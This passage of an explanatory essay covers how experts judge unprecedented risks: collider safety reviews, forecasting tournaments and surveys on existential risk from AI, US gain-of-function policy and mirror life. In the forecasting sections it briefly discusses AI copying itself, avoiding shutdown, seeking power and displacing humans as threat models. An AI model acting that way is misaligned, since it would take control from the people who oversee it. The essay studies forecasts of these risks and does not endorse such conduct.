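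After Kent's criticism, the panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised review. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. He suggested a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even ignoring future generations, based on a comparison with existing radiation policy.

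That limit may be too strict. Kent accepts that basic research might lead to discoveries that save many lives, which could justify a somewhat higher risk. His point that physicists have no special skill in setting the limit is harder to answer. He cites a report that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The scientists' analysis contained no such number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up.

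### CERN's later reviews

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, studied similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and 2008. By then, developments in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's argument that colliders could not make black holes. In the second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate through Hawking radiation before reaching the detector walls. They also use new data from RHIC, which made strangelet production seem less likely.

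Nobody had observed a black hole evaporating through Hawking radiation, so two physicists also made a safety argument that did not depend on it. Cosmic rays would produce black holes in dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers still see them.

The colliders' safe operation is weak evidence of the reviews' quality, since even a machine with a 1-in-100,000 risk would almost certainly have run safely. The criticism the reviews attracted is better evidence. Critics found mistakes in how physicists had stated the risk, and theorists undermined one of the reviews' premises, but other arguments supported the same conclusion. On this record, the panels did fairly well on the physics but poorly at judging what risk was acceptable.

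### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A safety report can be mistaken in a way that its own probability does not cover. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the safety argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". A report normally provides only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total is:

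10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. No scientific argument is nearly reliable enough to justify that much confidence on its own.

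A 1-in-1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model ignored reactions involving one form of lithium. One analysis of strangelets had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent.

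The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so a second argument as reliable as the first would cut the total risk in the example to about two in a billion. CERN's case on black holes had this structure, though arguments that share a theory or measurements can fail together.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the LHC. In one illustration, they accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought nobody could assume without a substantial argument. But a bridge can be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. Without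 an independent reason to suspect danger, someone could use the same formula to condemn almost any new machine. The formula is more useful for deciding which parts of a safety case need checking than for producing a final figure.

### Counting false alarms

The panels on AI and colliders were asked about dangers that many people thought exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner examined how often such suspicions are right by reviewing cases in which critics claimed that governments had acted against a nonexistent danger. Irish Environment reports that they reviewed 88 cases, which critics had called things like "environmental hoaxes" and "eco-myths".

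Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the cases they reviewed to be genuine regulatory false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation, and measures against a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, unresolved disputes, or alarms that had never led to regulation. The four false alarms mainly cost money, but the swine flu vaccinations also caused some deaths.

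Hansen and Tickner selected their 88 cases because somebody had complained about them, so the four false alarms they found don't show how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Their list leaves out false alarms that nobody disputed, and calculating a rate would require a list of all precautionary measures, including the successful ones. Some of the unresolved disputes may also turn out to be false alarms. The review does show that an accusation of scaremongering is weak evidence that experts were wrong.

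### What survivors cannot observe

A record like this one cannot include a mistake that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. If 20 panels each approved an experiment with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would see a perfect record.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the collider reviews had overlooked this problem when RHIC had been running for about five years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers when the Earth formed instead of relying on its survival alone. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, so such catastrophes must be rare. The paper concludes that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument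 of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the reasoning contained a fundamental error, and that even 10⁻¹² would be too high for an experiment that might destroy the Earth.

Researchers could learn more about how well expert panels judge hazards by studying hazards that people survive. They could list every panel on, say, new chemicals and medical techniques, and compare each judgement with what happened. Choosing the panels before looking at the outcomes would avoid collecting only famous failures. Independent teams could also recheck old safety reports, which would give a better estimate of how often safety arguments are flawed than retractions in biomedical journals do.

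Panels could make their judgements easier to test by giving probabilities, dates and the early signs that would change their minds. Chan and colleagues do some of this by proposing that AI companies report how much of their research is automated, how fast their systems improve, and how they divide spending between people and computing power. Outsiders could then estimate *r* more accurately and see whether limits on computing power were slowing progress, without waiting to find out whether an intelligence explosion happens.

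## Whether structured debate makes experts accurate or brings them to agree

Expert panels usually discuss a danger before they report on it. Discussion might make their judgements more accurate, bring them to agree, or clarify what they disagree about. It can do one of these without the others. If five physicists start with different wrong estimates and talk until they settle on another wrong one, they agree but are no more accurate, and officials who see only the final report may mistake their unanimity for evidence that the estimate is right. Two camps may also finish a debate as far apart as they began, but able to name the observation that would change their minds.

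### Experiments with known answers

Accuracy is easiest to measure when researchers already know the answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi panels, whose members exchange anonymous answers, with other groups. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They were more accurate than the plain average of people's separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. These counts do not show how large the advantage was, and many of the participants were students answering almanac questions.

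Delphi may be only slightly more accurate than face-to-face meetings. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) had 227 people answer ten factual questions using face-to-face meetings, Delphi or one of two other methods, with 11 groups for each method. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Delphi did better than the meetings on two questions and equally well on the other eight. Participants nevertheless preferred talking in person, so their satisfaction with a meeting is a poor guide to its accuracy.

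Agreement can also grow without accuracy improving. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts about Switzerland five times, and paid them for accuracy. Students who saw one another's answers between rounds converged and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not improve. These students saw only numbers, whereas members of a Delphi panel also see one another's reasons.

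Exchanging reasons seems to make estimates more accurate. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, which they answered first alone and then in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave a better estimate than averaging all 5,180 individual answers. An organiser with twenty experts might therefore do better with four separate panels than with one large panel, because a mistake that spreads through one group cannot reach the others.

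Debate has also helped people forecast real events. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes the geopolitical forecasting tournaments run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. They drew on about 5,000 volunteers and identified the most accurate 2 per cent as superforecasters. In the tournaments' first year, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. The tournament questions resolved fairly soon, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

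Like-minded people often become more extreme after talking to one another, which psychologists call group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie gathered 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups from their own city (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions anonymously. On a climate treaty, the Colorado Springs average fell by about two points on a ten-point scale. Opinions grew more alike within each group and further apart between the two cities. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by mixing people of different views, but a panel drawn from a single research field is at greater risk.

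### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of these experiments concerned unprecedented dangers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute applied structured debate to such dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 89 experts had worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The other 80 participants were superforecasters, mostly generalists.

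*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers, describes how the organisers gradually widened the debate over 59 questions. There were four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone forecast again.
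3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and updated their forecasts.
4. Participants considered the arguments of another merged group before they gave their final answers.

Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded accuracy on nearer events, arguments that persuaded other people, and correct guesses about what others would forecast. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, since the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

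The table gives the median probabilities by 2100. The totals are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the figures for AI, where the expert column covers AI specialists only, are from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
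| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed almost as much about nuclear war as about AI, although the gap in percentage points was smallest for nuclear war and largest for AI. The experts' median estimate for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.074 per cent, a ratio of about seven. The ratio for AI was about eight.

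The two groups agreed much more closely when they had past data to extrapolate. Alexander notes that they made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed more about engineered pandemics and AI, for which they had no such data.

The debate hardly changed these positions. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the tournament's first report, describes minimal convergence after months of discussion, millions of words and thousands of forecasts. The organisers found that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

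### Why they did not converge

This is puzzling if participants were only looking for the truth, because two people who respect each other's judgement should both become less sure when they learn that they disagree by a factor of eight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when they were unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong soon. To support this, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

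That finding is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with a sincere expectation that AI will progress at an ordinary pace for several years and become dangerous later. Only the long-range forecasts of someone who expected this would look extreme. The finding also does not explain why the superforecasters did not change their forecasts.

Participants often blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was relatively worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, but he wanted to discuss a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He also noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten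 his reasoning. His team had a dozen members, most of whom used anonymous usernames. This anonymity may have made people less willing to engage with one another, although anonymity also protects dissenters.

According to a commenter on the Institute's announcement, 51 per cent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. The experts' median forecasts may therefore differ from those of experts in general.

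The format in which the organisers asked for small probabilities may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave odds, such as "1 in 10 million", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller could change the estimates by as much as the two groups differed.

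Alexander did not take part, but he changed his estimate more than most participants did. He had put the chance of extinction through AI at 33 per cent, and after reading the results he lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent. That was still far above either group's estimate, and he observed that the participants had set him an example by refusing to defer to one another.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

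By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. (The Forecasting Research Institute now counts 172 questions rather than 59 because many had several parts.) The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the 3rd percentile of participants.

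Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than experts did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of AI systems' mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the last covers gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
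|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts thought these outcomes about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they too were surprised by all four. The four questions are not independent tests, because faster progress in language models explains all the results. Anyone who missed that general trend would probably have missed all four.

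Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have known more about what was technically possible than about how slowly companies would build it.

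Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the present trend will continue. These rules do well when most questions concern rare events or slowly changing quantities, as many of these questions did. They would be much less useful for warning of a new danger, because the no-change rule never predicts one.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extrapolated trend. Taking a median requires no debate, since an analyst can combine forecasts from people who have never spoken. To measure what the debate added, the organisers would have to compare forecasts made before and after it, and preferably assign some people at random to keep working alone.

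The Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100, but all the correlations were close to zero. A track record is the usual reason to trust superforecasters over specialists, but accuracy in this tournament gave no reason to favor either the more worried or the less worried participants. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, since it is hard to distinguish very good forecasters from fairly good ones with only 38 questions, many of them about rare events that did not happen.

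### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers chose 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

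For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

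The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but the debate probably caused only part of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have lowered their estimates even without the debate.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the remaining disagreement. Alexander had suggested that many people in the 2022 tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. Misunderstanding or lack of effort was unlikely to explain the disagreement this time, because both groups had worked for many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well.

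Their different expectations about the near future explained little of the gap. The most useful shared crux was whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, a question that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, might answer by 2030. Even that answer was expected to narrow the median pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects made poor cruxes.

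The two groups would also change their minds in response to different evidence. For sceptics, it would mostly be demonstrations of AI systems seeking power or the development of lethal technologies. For concerned participants, it would mostly be progress in making AI reliably pursue its developers' aims. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted than another theoretical argument would be, though it does not by itself answer the question about copying and shutdown.

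Longer-range expectations explained much more of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

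The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the fact that humans had often wiped out a continent's large mammals after arriving there. They also gave more weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. Nobody yet knows whether people who trust such arguments make better forecasts.

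The collaboration did make the dispute clearer. Officials who read the report can see that arguing about whether powerful AI will arrive this century would waste time, and that the period between its arrival and any loss of human control deserves more study. They can also see which policies the disagreement affects. On a simple comparison of costs and expected losses, the two groups would disagree only about precautions that cost between 0.12 and 20 per cent of the loss from an existential catastrophe. A precaution costing 0.1 per cent of that loss would be worthwhile even at the sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12 per cent. Several sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high.

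### The expert panel on AI in 2026

The Institute now also tracks opinion over time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that questioning the same people repeatedly can help to distinguish changes of mind from noise. If different people answer each survey, opinion may appear to shift even when nobody has changed their mind.

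LEAP has no debate, so it offers a rough comparison with the tournament. In spring 2026 the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040, as it had the previous summer, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months.

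The most obvious explanation is that the participants had all watched AI improve. That evidence seems to have brought their views closer together, which months of argument had not done. But this question was about AI's importance rather than its danger, and the gap was only 0.36 points to begin with. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

Superforecasters now expect some developments sooner than experts do. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from one and a half hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of just over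 three hours before the survey closed.

These forecasts may still underestimate the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts somewhat less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too. His comparison covers predictions of how fast AI will improve, which is a different question from whether it will kill people.

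LEAP members considered that danger between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress. Separate forecasts help to show whether two people disagree about how fast AI will improve or how dangerous it will be once it does.

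Superforecasters, who were less worried than experts about larger disasters, were more worried about smaller ones. They gave a median chance of 70 per cent that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether such an event would serve as a warning and lead governments to act before a larger catastrophe.

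The panel has also considered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and 1.65 million if it was slow. Anyone who cites the panel in favour of slowing AI down should also mention this difference. The survey closed on 7 July, before OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, so the forecasts don't take the attack into account.

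Some LEAP results are easy to misread. In an early question, members estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, but the Institute's report presented their estimates as the probabilities of those scenarios. Critics objected, and the Institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the 2026 survey, the experts' median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence was also a forecast of when most of the panel would agree that it existed, assuming they did so before 2100.

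### What the answers in 2030 could settle

Many more of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on global temperature, disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons. The Institute will then be able to test whether people who forecast accurately two or three years ahead also do so eight years ahead, and whether the best medium-range forecasters are more or less worried about 2100. A clear link between accuracy and concern would give officials some reason to prefer one group's long-range estimates.

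The answer to a single forecasting question could be strong evidence about which group had the better model of AI progress, or almost no evidence. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, an official who had trusted the two groups equally should think the experts nine times as likely as the superforecasters to have had the better model. If he does not, the odds move only from even to about 52 to 48 in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups expected that result.

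The questions from the adversarial collaboration have a similar limit. By 2030 it should be clearer whether AI systems have the abilities that worried the concerned group. But the sceptics also expected very capable AI this century. They doubted that it would soon seek to harm people, that it could kill everyone if it did, and that society would respond badly. AI could pass every test of ability set for 2030 without resolving any of those doubts.

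## Steering research without a ban in virus experiments and mirror life

Funders cannot wait for forecasters to agree before deciding which experiments to support. They can, however, refuse to pay for a field's most dangerous branch while the rest continues. If deliberation can redirect research in this way, a moratorium on the whole field is stricter than necessary. American officials have been trying to redirect research this way since 2012 with experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Biologists began more recently with mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses.

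### The bird flu experiments and the pause of 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters of such gain-of-function research said it would show health officials which mutations to look for in wild birds. Critics replied that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

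The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, first recommended that journals publish the results without the methods. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended to a year. After seeing revised papers, the board changed its advice in March, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

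This was a voluntary halt like the one before Asilomar, but it began after the crucial experiments instead of before them. The flu researchers also said they needed the time to explain the benefits of their work, so they had largely made up their minds about its value. They resumed the work in January 2013 in countries where the government had settled the conditions for it.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

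In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause. The halt affected 21 projects, but over the next three years the NIH exempted ten of them, including research that could help test MERS treatments. The original criteria had therefore covered a good deal of work that officials wanted to continue.

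While the advisory board deliberated, the National Academies held two public meetings, and the NIH commissioned a risk-benefit analysis of about a thousand pages from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon mostly estimated how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one, because the data on laboratory accidents were too poor to calculate reliable absolute probabilities. In May 2016 the board concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no new controls, but it recommended extra review for a small subset that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

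The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework along these lines in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause. An agency that wanted to fund such a project had to refer it to a departmental panel, which considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses were exempt.

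Only three projects are publicly known to have gone through this review in its first five years. In 2018 the department approved bird flu research at Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, which allowed the two groups that had started the controversy to resume related work with federal money. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby objected that the department kept the panel's membership and reasoning secret. Other critics thought too few projects reached the panel. For example, the NIH had decided that bat coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not meet the definition, so the panel never considered it. Many virologists complained instead that vague rules and long delays discouraged useful research.

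A total of three could mean that scientists had moved away from the most dangerous experiments, or that funders were not referring them. Nobody published a count of how many projects should have been referred, so the total does not show whether the framework steered research.

### The funding ban of 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that made universities as well as funders responsible for spotting dangerous work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels,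 a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (dated 20 July 2026), forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Work that might produce such an outcome can still receive federal funding, but only after a new independent body has reviewed it.

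A virologist who wants to study how a bird virus might adapt to mammals must first declare in writing whether the project could become dangerous. If it could, she and a committee at her university prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it will not produce a dangerous virus. The independent body should give its recommendation within 90 days. If the work produces something dangerous anyway, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

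This procedure could steer research quite directly, since a project that is too dangerous as first designed may be acceptable if modified. But it starts with the researcher's own judgement, and the Asilomar organisers had noticed how readily scientists trust their own experiments. The body may therefore audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. Privately funded research remains a larger gap. Institutions that receive federal funds must report dangerous work paid for by others, but the U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation.

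Microbiologists objected mainly to the breadth of the definition. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would impede responses to future outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, preferred spending on safer facilities and training. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, however, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed a ban that covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also approved of reviewing grey areas case by case, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might try.

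Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Until both the guidance and the review body are in place, Trump's 2025 suspension continues to cover work that is only potentially dangerous. The NIH is also rewriting the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards and relaxing the requirements for low-risk research.

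Deliberation had a limited effect in this case. It narrowed the 2014 pause to a small class of experiments, and the exemptions kept some useful projects going. But it never produced a boundary that both sides accepted, and the strictest rule came from a presidential order. Governments have also changed the rules so often that nobody has had time to measure the effect of any one version.

### How mirror life went from a goal to a warning

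In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. They settled on mirror bacteria, as Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. They thought such microbes might reveal how life began and make new medicines. "Everybody thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group hoping to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

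In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, others warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. But the 2019 meeting included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Glass told Ornes that chemists had not realised how far biologists had come in building cells from scratch, and biologists had not realised how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. A group of experts can miss a hazard that specialists in neighbouring fields would see more easily, even when a warning has already been published.

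The push to reassess came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the adversarial collaboration on AI, had been investigating catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, and none could.

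From late 2023 the group made this search more systematic. Its organisers asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. This was better than asking a panel whether it was concerned, because one good counterargument could have refuted the hypothesis. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, was among those who changed their minds. Glass said he began to feel ill when he realised that his past twenty years of work might help to cause a catastrophe.

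In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They estimated that building a mirror organism was at least a decade away, and recommended against doing so unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support the attempt.

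The foundation looks for catastrophic risks, so it is more likely than most to believe it has found one. It has since helped to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the charity that organises much of the discussion. But several signatories were giving up a goal of their own, which makes them harder to dismiss as alarmists. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also notes that a German government committee on biological safety independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings.

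### Why a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system

Many biological molecules have a "handedness", or chirality. Like left and right hands, a molecule and its mirror image have the same parts but can't be turned to match each other. WHO explains that the amino acids in natural proteins are almost exclusively left-handed and the sugars in living things are right-handed. Molecules interact by fitting together, so a mirror-image molecule often fits its natural partner badly, like a left hand in a right-hand glove.

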